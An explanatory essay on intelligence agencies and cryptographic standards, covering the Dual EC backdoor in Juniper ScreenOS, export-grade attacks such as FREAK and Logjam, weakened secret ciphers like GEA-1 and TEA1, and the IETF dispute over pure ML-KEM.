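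Juniper took two precautions. It used its own point Q instead of the one in the NIST standard, and it fed Dual EC's output into an older generator, X9.31, so that outsiders would never see the raw output an attacker needs. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys*, took apart dozens of versions of ScreenOS to see whether these precautions worked. The first helps only if nobody knows the secret number *d* that matches Juniper's Q, and Juniper has never shown how it chose the point. The second failed completely because of a programming error:

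1. When ScreenOS needs random bytes, its main routine sets a counter to 0.
2. The main routine calls a second routine, which gets 32 bytes from Dual EC to restart X9.31. The second routine leaves those bytes in a shared output area and sets the same counter to 32.
3. The main routine should now overwrite the output area with bytes from X9.31, continuing for as long as the counter is 31 or less. The counter is already at 32, so it writes nothing.
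4. ScreenOS collects the contents of the output area, which are 32 raw bytes from Dual EC.

In ScreenOS 6.1, the second routine could not change the counter. The laboratory that validated ScreenOS under FIPS did not notice that the X9.31 generator never ran.

An attacker also had to see enough of this output, at least 26 bytes from a single point. As in TLS, each side of a new VPN connection sends one random number unencrypted and keeps another secret. Version 6.1 sent only 20 random bytes, but version 6.2 sent 32, including a full 30-byte block. Version 6.2 also began generating the public numbers in advance, usually before the secret ones. An eavesdropper who knew *d* could therefore often record a single connection and run the generator forwards from the public number to the secret one.

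All these changes arrived in the same release as Dual EC, which is suspicious. But as far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made them, and the software alone isn't enough to establish why. The shared counter could easily be the result of carelessness.

### The change of Q in 2012

Sometime before August 2012, an intruder altered the ScreenOS source code, replacing only the x-coordinate of Q and the answer that the software expected when it tested its own generator. Juniper then sent the intruder's Q to its customers in official updates for more than three years.

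Replacing Q was enough because whoever chooses Q can easily know the matching *d*, and everything else the attack required had been in ScreenOS since 2008. The swap also shut out anyone who knew the *d* for Juniper's original point, so the access was still exclusive but now belonged to someone else. The new output looked as random as the old, and no outside test of the device could have revealed the difference. To get the same access to a product with a secure random number generator, an intruder would have had to make much larger changes, which somebody would have been more likely to notice.

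Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that a code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. Besides the new Q, the code included a master password that gave administrator access to the devices. In 2013, after the Snowden stories, Juniper had assured customers that its own curve points and the X9.31 generator protected them, although its updates already contained the intruder's Q. Its first repair in 2015 restored its original Q and left Dual EC in place. Juniper agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

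To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper VPN device, installed a Q for which they knew *d*, and connected to it in three common configurations. They decrypted all three connections, each from its own recorded traffic alone. One configuration also required the attacker to know or guess a password shared by the two ends, so customers who used it with a strong password were still safe.

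Nobody has shown publicly that the intruder read a customer's traffic. According to Fortune (2015), Juniper had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws. This is weak reassurance, because an eavesdropper who only records and decrypts traffic leaves no trace on the device. Juniper warned customers that they could not tell whether this had happened.

### Who changed it, and how much Dual EC mattered

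In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" but did not name the state. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators had concluded it was China. Bloomberg named APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. According to Bloomberg, Juniper discovered in 2012 that hackers had stolen ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, but thought they were only stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg also reported that the hackers returned soon afterwards, without Juniper noticing, and altered the code on the server where Juniper prepared new versions.

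China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. The attribution does rest on anonymous sources and an unpublished document, and the two news organisations may have spoken to the same people. Bloomberg's 2014 date for the second backdoor also conflicts with the software, because Checkoway and colleagues found the master password in a version released in April 2013. The evidence makes China the most likely culprit but is well short of proof.

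Juniper's letter also says that Dual EC "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion, which is the best argument against blaming the algorithm. This is correct about how the hackers got in. A better generator would not have made NetScreen's customers safe, because anyone who can rewrite a product's source code can add any backdoor they like. The master password worked without Dual EC and went unnoticed for more than two and a half years. But to use the password, the hackers had to log in to each device, which left a small record unless they deleted it. Dual EC let them read traffic from a distance after changing one number.

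### Export-grade encryption

The weakness in export-grade encryption was never secret. Until 2000, American companies could not freely sell strong encryption abroad. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that products with 40-bit keys generally qualified for the lighter of two sets of export controls. For RSA, a method that relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into primes, the limit was 512 bits. (RSA keys have to be much longer than cipher keys because factoring is much faster than trying every key.)

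Netscape designed SSL, the forerunner of TLS, under these rules, which were meant to leave foreigners with encryption that the NSA could break. An American web server had to offer strong encryption to American browsers and weak encryption to exported ones, so the browser and server opened each connection by agreeing on a method that both supported.

The government gave up most of these limits in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and it issued new regulations the following January. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999. The next version of TLS deprecated the export options, but programmers left the code for them in their libraries, and many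 servers kept accepting them.

### FREAK and Logjam

Fifteen years later, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, described what happened when they sent TLS software messages in the wrong order. Several widely used libraries, including OpenSSL and Apple's, accepted an export-grade RSA key even when they had asked for a strong one. This made possible an attack called FREAK, which researchers announced on 3 March 2015. The attacker has to control part of the network between a browser and a server:

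1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA, and the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA.
2. The server, which still supports the old option, replies with a 512-bit key and its own genuine signature.
3. The browser accepts the key because of the bug and uses it to encrypt a secret from which both sides will derive the session key.
4. The attacker, who has already factored the 512-bit key, decrypts the secret and can then read and alter the whole session.

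Factoring a key took about 7.5 hours and cost $104 in rented computing time, as Matthew Green explained in *Attack of the week* (2015). The attacker could do this beforehand, because many servers made one weak key when they started up and reused it until they restarted, often days later. Some servers also shared keys. A week after the announcement, a team from Royal Holloway, University of London, scanned servers and found 664,336 duplicates, according to Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys*.

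Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet every day to see which servers still accepted export-grade RSA.

| Group of servers | 3 March 2015 | 10 March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Servers for the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

Most of the vulnerable servers in the first row belonged to a few companies that host content for many websites, which probably explains why the share fell so quickly. The limit was meant for foreigners, but it now exposed Americans who used vulnerable sites, including nsa.gov, whitehouse.gov and the page where the public sends tips to the FBI. The NSA's public website holds little that is secret, but an informant's message to the FBI could be very sensitive.

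Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced a second attack, Logjam, on 20 May. It targets Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two computers agree on a public prime number, send each other numbers calculated from their own secrets, and arrive at a shared key. To find the key, an eavesdropper has to work back from one of the exchanged numbers to the secret behind it, a problem known as the discrete logarithm. The export rules had limited the prime to 512 bits.

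FREAK depended on a bug in the browser, but Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself. The server signed its prime without signing the name of the option it had chosen. If an attacker switched the connection to the export option, the browser received a short prime with a valid signature and could not detect the switch. All modern browsers were vulnerable, as were 8.4% of the million most popular sites and 14.8% of the mail servers that could encrypt their connections.

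Almost all the work of finding a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime, and most servers had copied their primes from the same software. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 82% of the vulnerable popular sites used one prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, partly on 2,000 to 3,000 otherwise idle processor cores, the team could typically break each connection in 70 seconds.

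A third attack, DROWN, followed in March 2016. It used SSLv2, a protocol from 1995 whose export version sent all but 40 bits of each key unencrypted. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that only 17% of secure web servers still supported SSLv2, but 33% were vulnerable because many others shared a key with one that did.

Researchers demonstrated these attacks and helped companies repair the software. Their work proves that outsiders could use the weakness, but not that criminals or foreign states did. FREAK and Logjam also required the attacker to alter traffic, which is harder and riskier than listening. Even so, anyone with $104 and control of a network could exploit a weakness meant for a government with a vast budget.

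### Money, secrets and law

The access in these cases and in DES depended on three different barriers, which failed in different ways.

| Barrier | Example | How it fails | How long it lasted | Can users see it failing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The 56-bit DES key | Computing gets cheaper | 21 years, until a small charity could afford a search machine | Yes, anyone can estimate the cost |
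| A secret number | Dual EC in ScreenOS | Someone steals *d* or replaces Q | Under four years, until the intruder replaced Q | No, Juniper took over three years to notice |
| Law | Export-grade RSA | The weak option reaches people the law meant to protect | Four years from SSLv2 to the first factoring of a 512-bit key, and 20 to the $104 attack | Yes, but few people looked |

When only cost keeps an attack exclusive to one agency, every large state soon has access to it. The cost fell gradually for DES, but the estimated cost of an attack can also drop sharply within a few years. In 2015, Adrian and colleagues estimated that a machine to break one 1024-bit Diffie–Hellman prime a year would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They later reduced this to about $13 million, mostly because they had better information about the calculation. Breaking one widely shared prime of that size would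 have let an eavesdropper read connections to 66% of the VPN servers in their 2015 survey. The researchers think the NSA may have done this already, since leaked documents describe it decrypting VPN traffic in a way consistent with such an attack. At $13 million, many other governments could afford the machine too.

A secret number doesn't get easier to guess in the same way, so it could in principle protect the agency's access for decades. But when that protection fails, it fails suddenly and perhaps without anyone knowing. An intruder who replaces Q gains access to one company's product, while someone who stole the *d* for the points in the NIST standard could attack every product that used those points and exposed enough output.

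The law was the weakest barrier because it controlled who received weak encryption, not who could break it. Even that control worked poorly. Green notes that foreigners could easily get around the checks on downloads of strong browsers, or write the software themselves. Many of the intended targets could therefore escape the limit while it was in force, and the weak encryption it left behind affected everyone else long after its repeal.

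### The original secret

Defenders of agency-only access can point out that nobody in the Juniper case is known to have broken or stolen a secret. The intruder replaced Juniper's Q, which suggests they didn't know the secret number *d* for it. There is also no public evidence that anyone outside the NSA ever obtained the *d* for the standard's own points. And a single number is easier to guard than the hacking tools the Shadow Brokers published, because it never has to leave the agency's most secure building, while operators have to use the tools against other people's computers.

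This argument gives good reason to think the key stayed secret, but it is weaker as a defence of the design. The case for NOBUS depends on users staying safe from everyone else, and ScreenOS users weren't safe once an intruder could take over the access by changing one constant. The lack of evidence about the original *d* also proves little, since a foreign agency that had it would keep quiet. The NSA seems to have become more cautious. Three former senior intelligence figures told Reuters that before seeking a backdoor, the agency must now weigh the possible fallout and arrange for some kind of warning if adversaries discover and manipulate it.

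Someone outside the NSA who had the original *d* could prove that the secret had spread beyond the agency by multiplying the standard's Q by *d* and showing that the result is P. No similar test could prove that the secret had stayed with the NSA. The best evidence of that would be the agency's own records of whether it kept *d* and who could use it.

The most important missing fact about Juniper is where its first Q came from. If the Pentagon or the NSA supplied it and kept *d*, then a foreign state probably took over a working American backdoor. If Juniper generated Q at random and nobody kept *d*, there was no agency access to take over, and the case shows only how easily someone could turn the design into a backdoor. In June 2020, members of Congress asked the company who had generated Q and how, according to Law Street Media's *Congress Questions Juniper Networks About Firewall Vulnerability*.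 Juniper didn't answer either question in its letter the following month. Checkoway and colleagues think the company's old emails, code history and engineers might provide the answers.

The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had a "lessons learned" report on the incident, but later said it could not find the document. In January 2021 ten members of Congress asked the agency to provide the report and explain what it had known when NIST approved the algorithm, according to FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021). They set a deadline of 26 February. That September, Wyden told Bloomberg that the NSA had refused to answer his questions.

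## Can the other participants detect or prevent a weakened standard?

Juniper's customers had no way to notice that somebody had replaced Q. Participants in a standards body have a better chance of noticing a weakness, because they can read drafts, ask questions and vote. People who welcome an agency's help with standards count on the other participants to catch a bad contribution, while those who regard the agency as an attacker expect them to miss it, or to notice it and be ignored.

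### How long outsiders took

In the table below, the effective key is the number of bits an attacker really has to search.

| Standard | Could outsiders read it? | Advertised strength | Effective key | Time until outsiders published the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Yes | 56 bits | 56 bits | Months (1975) |
| Dual EC | Yes | 128 bits | About 15 bits, for someone who knows *d* | 3 years (2004 to 2007) |
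| Kuznyechik, a Russian cipher | Yes | 256 bits | No published attack from its odd table | 4 years for the table (2012 to 2016) |
| GEA-1, for mobile data | No | 64 bits | 40 bits | 23 years (1998 to 2021) |
| TEA1, for emergency and industrial radio | No | 80 bits | 32 bits | About 28 years (1995 to 2023) |

A machine that searches 40 bits in 18 minutes would need 585 years to search a real 64-bit key, but only about four seconds to search 32 bits.

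Whether a standard was published probably explains most of the difference in how long its problems took to find. Outsiders found the problems in the public standards within a few years, but took more than two decades to find those in the secret ones. Five cases are too few for a firm rule, though, and the table can't include weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

An early warning doesn't guarantee a repair either. Hellman objected to the DES key in 1975, but NIST didn't withdraw the cipher until 2005. The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which the NSA designed and NIST proposed in 1991, is another example. A DSA signer must pick a new secret number *k* for every signature. Part of the signature is *s* = (*h* + *xr*)/*k*, modulo a prime, where *h* is the message's fingerprint, *x* is the private key and *r* is a public value calculated from *k*. If two signatures use the same *k*, they also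 have the same *r*, so anyone can calculate *k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂) and then *x*.

The signature scheme DSA needs a new secret number for each signature, and reusing one can expose the signing key. Bernstein's *Standardization for the black hat* recalls that the cryptographer Ronald Rivest warned in 1992 that users were "given enough rope" to hang themselves. NIST standardised DSA anyway. In 2010 hackers showed that Sony had reused the number when signing PlayStation 3 software with the elliptic-curve version of DSA, which let them forge Sony's signature. Other signature schemes of the same family have this weakness too, so it isn't evidence of sabotage.

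### Two secret ciphers: GEA-1 and TEA1

GPRS carried internet data on second-generation mobile phones. An expert group at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed GEA-1 in 1998 to encrypt this data, and ETSI gave the specification only to manufacturers who agreed to keep it secret. Christof Beierle and colleagues published the first full analysis in 2021, after receiving the cipher from an anonymous source.

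GEA-1 turns the key into a 64-bit seed and copies the seed, shifted by different amounts, into three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits. Each register then produces a stream of bits, and the XOR of the three streams encrypts the data. The 31-bit and 33-bit registers hold 64 bits between them, so they ought to have up to 2⁶⁴ possible starting states. Because of the shifts the designers chose, they have only 2⁴⁰. An attacker who knows 65 bits of the combined stream can use this as follows:

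1. List the output of the 32-bit register for each of its 2³² starting states.
2. For each of the 2⁴⁰ starting states of the other two registers, calculate their output and XOR it with the known stream.
3. Look for the result in the list. A match reveals the state of all three registers, and the key follows from that.

Beierle and colleagues tried a million random variants of GEA-1's registers, and none was nearly as weak. They concluded that the designers had deliberately hidden the weakness to limit the cipher to 40 bits of security. ETSI then told journalists that it had followed export rules that limited the cipher's strength. The mathematics and ETSI's statement make this the best-established case of a hidden weakness in a shared standard, although neither shows which government asked for it. In 2013, ETSI had told phone makers to drop GEA-1, but the researchers found it in phones released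 in 2018.

ETSI also wrote TETRA, a radio standard for police forces, railways, ports and power companies. Researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted its secret ciphers from a Motorola radio and announced their findings in 2023. TEA1, the cipher for commercial users and export, compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting. An ordinary laptop can find the 32-bit value in about a minute. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and again cited export controls. It also said it had specified TETRA's security together with national security agencies, which confirms that they took part but not what they asked for.

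The same export rules limited Netscape's browser to 40-bit keys, but anyone could find that out. A railway that bought TEA1 radios was told about an 80-bit key, so it had no reason to add a second layer of encryption. ETSI has since published the TETRA ciphers.

### The structure in a Russian table

A centre of Russia's FSB developed the cipher Kuznyechik, which uses a substitution table with 256 entries. The Russian hash function Streebog, a standard since 2012, uses the same table. The designers did not publish how they had made the table, and later said they had searched at random for one with good properties.

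In 2016 the cryptographer Léo Perrin and two colleagues showed that the table had a hidden structure, and in 2019 Perrin found a simpler description of it. This description treats each eight-bit number as an element of a finite field, a system of 256 elements in which one can add, multiply and divide. Multiplication sorts the 255 non-zero elements into 17 groups of 15. For 16 of these groups, the table sends the whole group into a single block of 16 outputs defined by addition. Only about 2⁸³ of the roughly 2¹⁶⁸⁴ possible tables of this size have such a structure, so a random table would have about a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰¹ chance of having it.

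The Russian side told ISO that nobody had imposed a secret structure on the table and that any table can be described in many ways. The second point is true but doesn't answer Perrin, because very few tables have a description this short. A deliberate structure is by far the more likely explanation.

The purpose of the table's structure is unknown. Structured tables can be easier to build into chips, and Perrin found no attack that uses this structure, though he found that another part of Streebog uses the same finite field, which might help an attacker. Outsiders detected the structure because the table was public, but they can't rule out an attack that only the table's designers know.

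### Constants from a public recipe

A designer can avoid some of this suspicion by deriving constants from a public recipe, such as hashing the digits of π. Cryptographers call the results "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". Generating Q this way would have prevented the suspected backdoor in Dual EC, because the designer would not have known the matching *d*.

Recipes protect less well against a weakness that affects enough of the possible constants, because the designer can try recipes until one produces a weak constant. In the 1990s the NSA supplied elliptic curves for NIST's signature standard by hashing starting values called seeds, but it did not explain where the seeds came from. The cryptographer Michael Scott pointed out in 1999 that if the agency knew of a flaw in one curve in a million, it could expect to find a flawed curve by trying about a million seeds.

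In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2014), Bernstein, Chou and colleagues extended this objection to recipes in which every step looks natural. They modelled the rules of Brainpool, a German-led group that had derived its curves from π and *e*. Under plausible versions of those rules, an attacker had enough freedom to target a vulnerability that affects one curve in a million. To demonstrate this, they started from the cosine of 1 and produced a respectable-looking curve whose coefficients contain the hexadecimal digits BADA55 (hexadecimal uses the letters A to F as digits). Six chosen hexadecimal digits appear in a given place by chance about once in 17 million tries.

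Such choices multiply quickly. Suppose a designer can choose among 20 famous constants, 10 ways to write them as bits, 10 hash functions, 10 ways to move on to the next candidate and 50 combinations of smaller details. That makes a million possible recipes, each of which would look innocent by itself.

To prevent this, a committee can fix the procedure before anyone knows the input. In 2015 a group of French cryptographers proposed using future national lottery draws as the input. Alternatively, each participant can publish the hash of a secret random number. Once every hash is published, the participants reveal their numbers and XOR them together. The result is unpredictable if at least one participant chose honestly, provided nobody can drop out after seeing the other numbers. Neither method helps with parts of a design that people must choose by judgement, such as the number of rounds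 in a cipher.

### Open competitions

In 1997 NIST asked cryptographers around the world to submit designs for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES. Fifteen designs qualified, and for two years the teams tried to break one another's ciphers and presented the results at public conferences. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The NSA tested the finalists' hardware performance but had designed none of them.

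A competition gives capable people a reason to look for faults, because breaking a rival's cipher improves their own chances. The AES designers also explained their substitution table, which is a well-known mathematical function (inversion in a field of 256 elements) followed by a simple fixed step. Outsiders could therefore check much more than they could with DES. Ten years after AES became a standard, the best published attack on the full cipher was only about four times faster than brute-force search.

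However, competitions take up a lot of expert attention. Bernstein notes that NIST's SHA-3 competition for a new hash function occupied 200 cryptographers for years, during which NIST also published at least a dozen other cryptographic documents. Reviewers caught a severe flaw in the encryption method EAX Prime just before NIST standardised it, but found an error in the security proofs of another method, GCM, years after standardisation. An agency that wanted to hide a weakness from reviewers would do better to put it in a dull supporting document, such as the one on random-number generators that contained Dual EC.

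Flaws can take years to find even under concentrated attention. NIST's competition for encryption that can resist quantum computers began in 2017 with 69 accepted submissions. *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that researchers have since broken 48% of them, and 36% of those that NIST had selected for the second round. One of the broken submissions, SIKE, survived almost five years of public review before two Belgian researchers broke it in 2022 on a single processor core.

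### Published reasons, and the refusal of Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and later proposed them to ISO. At first it did not explain its design choices or describe the attacks it had tried. Delegates from Germany, Japan, Israel and other allied countries objected. Reuters reported in 2017 that the agency had dropped the weaker versions to win support. It also released notes on the design that year, but critics found them incomplete. "I don't trust the designers," the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Reuters. ISO's encryption committee ended the project in April 2018.

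By then, outsiders had published dozens of papers on Simon and Speck without breaking a full version of either, so the committee may have rejected sound designs. Users lost little, because ISO had already standardised other ciphers for small devices. The refusal shows that allied delegates can stop an agency's proposal without proving that it is weak. However, it did not bind other ISO committees, and one of them approved both ciphers for radio-frequency tags later that year.

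A committee that requires an agency to publish its reasons will sometimes lose good advice, because even an honest agency may need to keep its reasons secret. In the 1970s, a full explanation of the DES tables would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a technique that could be used to attack other countries' ciphers. An explanation can also be misleading, as with the "increased assurance" that Don Johnson promised for Dual EC.

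### What NIST changed after Dual EC

Within days of the September 2013 newspaper stories, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the generator from a new draft in April 2014 and issued the final version without it in June 2015, nearly eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. The leak behind the newspaper stories, rather than new mathematics, prompted the change.

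NIST also asked an advisory committee to examine how the generator had got into the standard. The committee appointed seven outside experts, including Rivest and the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, and reported in July 2014. It found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise. It advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, keep better records, and use open competitions where possible. The committee wrote that NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted."

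In 2016 NIST adopted written principles for its cryptographic work, including openness, balance and technical merit. It promised to publish the comments it receives, credit NSA staff who help write a document, and review its standards regularly. These rules make it much harder for the NSA to supply constants anonymously, but they depend on NIST having enough experts of its own, and the two agencies still meet in private. In 2022 Bernstein sued to obtain NIST's records of the NSA's part in the post-quantum competition.

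### The dispute over hybrid encryption

The latest argument is about TLS, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains. Anyone can join an IETF working group by signing up to its mailing list. The group's chairs decide whether it has reached "rough consensus", and a separate steering group, the IESG, approves documents for publication.

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve key exchange that TLS has long used, and an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later. NIST's main replacement, ML-KEM, is based on a different mathematical problem, which involves grids of points called lattices. Most TLS software that uses ML-KEM runs it alongside the elliptic-curve exchange, an approach called hybrid encryption. In March 2024 a draft appeared that would let TLS use ML-KEM alone.

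Bernstein charges that the "NSA is trying to buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography." He bases this mainly on public emails. In June 2024 the NSA's William Layton wrote that the agency did not expect to support hybrids in national security systems. A year later his colleague Mike Jenkins wrote that it was looking for products with "standalone" ML-KEM. A Cisco employee said his company would implement the standalone version because customers were willing to buy it. On his cr.yp.to blog (2025), Bernstein compares the arguments of the NSA and GCHQ with the earlier claims for Dual EC.

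The emails prove that the NSA wants pure ML-KEM and that its purchasing influences suppliers. They don't show that the agency can break ML-KEM or hopes to. Its stated reasons are ordinary. In guidance for suppliers, it has said that it is confident in ML-KEM and that hybrids add complexity and require a second migration later. GCHQ's security arm, the NCSC, argued in 2023 that a hybrid will offer no extra protection once an attacker has a large quantum computer, and recommended hybrids only as an interim measure. Pure ML-KEM also leaves less code to maintain.

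Using pure ML-KEM saves little, though. The common hybrid adds 32 bytes in each direction to ML-KEM messages of more than 1,000 bytes. Software that supports the pure version will also need to keep the hybrid for years, so adding the pure version makes the software more complicated. The German and French cybersecurity agencies, which don't intercept foreign communications, have recommended hybrids.

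Supporters of the draft mostly don't argue that pure ML-KEM is safer. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Dukhovni, 2026) says publication would simply give people who choose pure ML-KEM a stable description of how to use it. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that working software already exists, and that groups that write mobile and Wi-Fi standards have asked for a document they can cite. *NSA up to their old tricks* (Salz, 2025) adds that ML-KEM, unlike Dual EC, came out of an open global competition. Salz is more credible on this point because he had opposed adopting the draft.

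ML-KEM's design also differs greatly from Dual EC's. It has no fixed point like Q that could be chosen to create a backdoor, because it generates a fresh matrix from a public seed for every key. To break it secretly, an agency would need a mathematical attack that outsiders have missed, and it couldn't be sure that a rival wouldn't find the same one. The NSA plans to protect American secrets with ML-KEM, which would be reckless if it knew of such an attack. The plan is not proof that ML-KEM is safe from the NSA, because Richard George said the agency had used Dual EC itself.

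### Votes and current status

The working group's decisions were contested at every stage.

| Date | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Call to adopt the pure draft | 20 for, 2 for with conditions, 7 against, by Bernstein's count. The chairs declared consensus |
| November 2025 | First last call in the working group | The chairs found no consensus to publish |
| February 2026 | Second last call | 22 to 21 against, by an opponent's count |
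| June to July 2026 | Third last call | The chairs declared rough consensus |
| 30 July to 13 August 2026 | Last call for the whole IETF | Decision passed to the IESG |

The 20 supporters in April 2025 included one employee each of the NSA, GCHQ and NIST. Without those three, support would have fallen only from 76% to 73%, so their votes did not decide that call. If the agencies influenced it, they did so through what they buy.

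On his campaign page, cr.yp.to (2026), Bernstein accused the NSA of "packing the room" for the third call after Jenkins posted to the group's list for the first time to support the draft. He also asked readers there to join the list and object. Newcomers were arriving on both sides, so the chairs had good reason not to rely on a simple count. They put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, they declined to release any further analysis. Ivezic thinks the decision was defensible but faults the chairs for withholding the analysis, since nobody outside can reproduce their figure. The IETF's governing bodies have rejected several of Bernstein's appeals.

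Melnikov (2026), a security reviewer, rated the pure draft "Ready" on 12 August in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*. The draft is meant to be informational, and the IETF's registry will carry an "N" beside the pure methods, meaning that the IETF has made no statement on their suitability. The hybrid has a "Y", for recommended. The IESG approved the hybrid on 18 June 2026, according to the IETF's record for *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3*, and the published standard is Kwiatkowski (2026). The objectors' remaining worry is that buyers will see a published IETF document and never look at the registry.

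One argument for the pure version has weakened since the dispute began. The draft's author originally said it was unclear whether US federal rules would allow hybrids. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), NIST has now confirmed that hybrid products can get FIPS validation. The NSA has separate purchasing rules, which require new commercial equipment for national security systems to support the agency's chosen algorithms by 2027, according to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

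### Why a hybrid needs less trust

In a hybrid connection, the browser and server carry out both key exchanges and get two shared secrets, one from the elliptic curve and one from ML-KEM. They join the two and run the result through a hash-based function to make the session key. An eavesdropper who has only one of the secrets can't calculate the key.

Someone who uses ML-KEM alone has to trust that the people who designed, selected and edited it left no weakness. A hybrid combines it with a second method and stays secure if either one is sound, and the user doesn't need to know which. A dishonest designer of one method gains nothing without also breaking the other. If each method had a 1 in 20 chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both would fail would be 1 in 400.

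Combining two encryption methods protected users when SIKE was broken in 2022. Bernstein estimates that tens of millions of TLS connections in a 2019 experiment used SIKE together with an elliptic curve. If SIKE had been the only protection, anyone who had recorded those connections could have decrypted them after the break. The NSA's programme for protecting classified data with commercial products similarly requires two independent layers of encryption.

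If one half is already weak, security depends on the other. Against a large quantum computer, for example, the elliptic curve adds nothing and only ML-KEM provides protection. Recent AI discoveries are relevant to both halves, although Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) says that the published one on lattices is not a practical break of ML-KEM.

The two halves of a hybrid also share a random-number generator. If its output is predictable, an attacker can calculate both secrets, so a hybrid would not have protected anyone from Dual EC. During the third last call, the security researcher Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that ML-KEM reveals one raw output of the generator to the other side of the connection. An ordinary eavesdropper doesn't see it, but a hostile client could use it to attack a server with a backdoored generator. The latest draft warns about this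 and cites Checkoway and colleagues.

Kyber, the competition entry that became ML-KEM, guarded against this problem by hashing the random value before using it. NIST removed that step from the final standard on the grounds that users must use a NIST-approved generator anyway, but its standard for approved generators included Dual EC until 2015.

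## Does secret knowledge of attacks protect the people who use a standard?

Reviewers can test a standard only against the attacks they know, and a signals intelligence agency may know others. People who trust agencies say that keeping such an attack secret protects users, because criminals and rival states can't use an attack they don't know about. People who distrust agencies reply that designers elsewhere will keep building ciphers that the attack can break, and that users can't tell whether an agency is protecting them or reading their messages.

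### What the silence about differential cryptanalysis cost

At the second DES workshop, participants complained that they couldn't assess the cipher fully because IBM would not share all its design criteria. According to the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the agency had asked IBM not to discuss publicly. IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, but outsiders could not read about it until 1990.

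Coppersmith explained that the attack worked against many ciphers, so publishing the criteria would have reduced the American lead over other countries in cryptography. DES users gained little from the secrecy, because the cipher's tables already resisted the attack. The secrecy gave more protection to people who relied on weaker ciphers, as long as no hostile agency found the attack. It also let the NSA keep using the attack against foreign systems, though no public document shows how often the agency did so.

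The secrecy hurt designers who didn't know about the attack. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, a cipher meant to run faster than DES in software. It had four rounds, while DES has sixteen. The Dutch cryptographer Bert den Boer broke it the next year with at most 10,000 chosen texts, and NTT doubled the number of rounds. Biham and Shamir then broke the eight-round version by differential cryptanalysis with at most a few thousand chosen texts, compared with 140 trillion for DES. They also showed that their attack was faster than brute-force search on every version with up to 31 rounds.

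FEAL's designers could not test their cipher against an attack that IBM and the NSA had kept secret for more than a decade, though they wanted speed and might have used too few rounds anyway. The secrecy hurt American designers too. Biham and Shamir used the same method against Khafre and Snefru, a cipher and a hash function by Ralph Merkle.

Designers adapted quickly once differential cryptanalysis was public. Xuejia Lai and James Massey had presented a new cipher in 1990. After learning of the attack, they strengthened their design and published the revision in 1991. The revised cipher, named IDEA, was used in early versions of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email.

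### The Meyer letter and the research grants

An attack stays secret longer if few outsiders are looking for it. According to Signal's *ndss keynote*, the American government had an effective monopoly on encryption in the decades before the 1970s, and there was little academic research. Then businesses began to network their computers, and academics began to study encryption. Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality* describes how the NSA rushed to gain authority over the spread of the academics' work.

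In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to an official of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, warning that some of its members' discussions and publications might violate American export regulations on cryptography. The official forwarded the letter to those members without comment. Reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

Hellman feared that he and his students could be prosecuted for publishing, so he sent Stanford's lawyer a memo asking for advice. In it he defended public research but conceded that secrecy about cryptographic discoveries had been very useful to the Allies in the Second World War. Hellman followed the lawyer's advice and presented his students' papers himself at a conference that October, because a long court case could have ruined the start of their careers.

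The Senate staff investigated the letter along with the allegations about DES. They concluded that Meyer had written it entirely on his own initiative. They found no government harassment of researchers and no university that had removed library material under NSA pressure.

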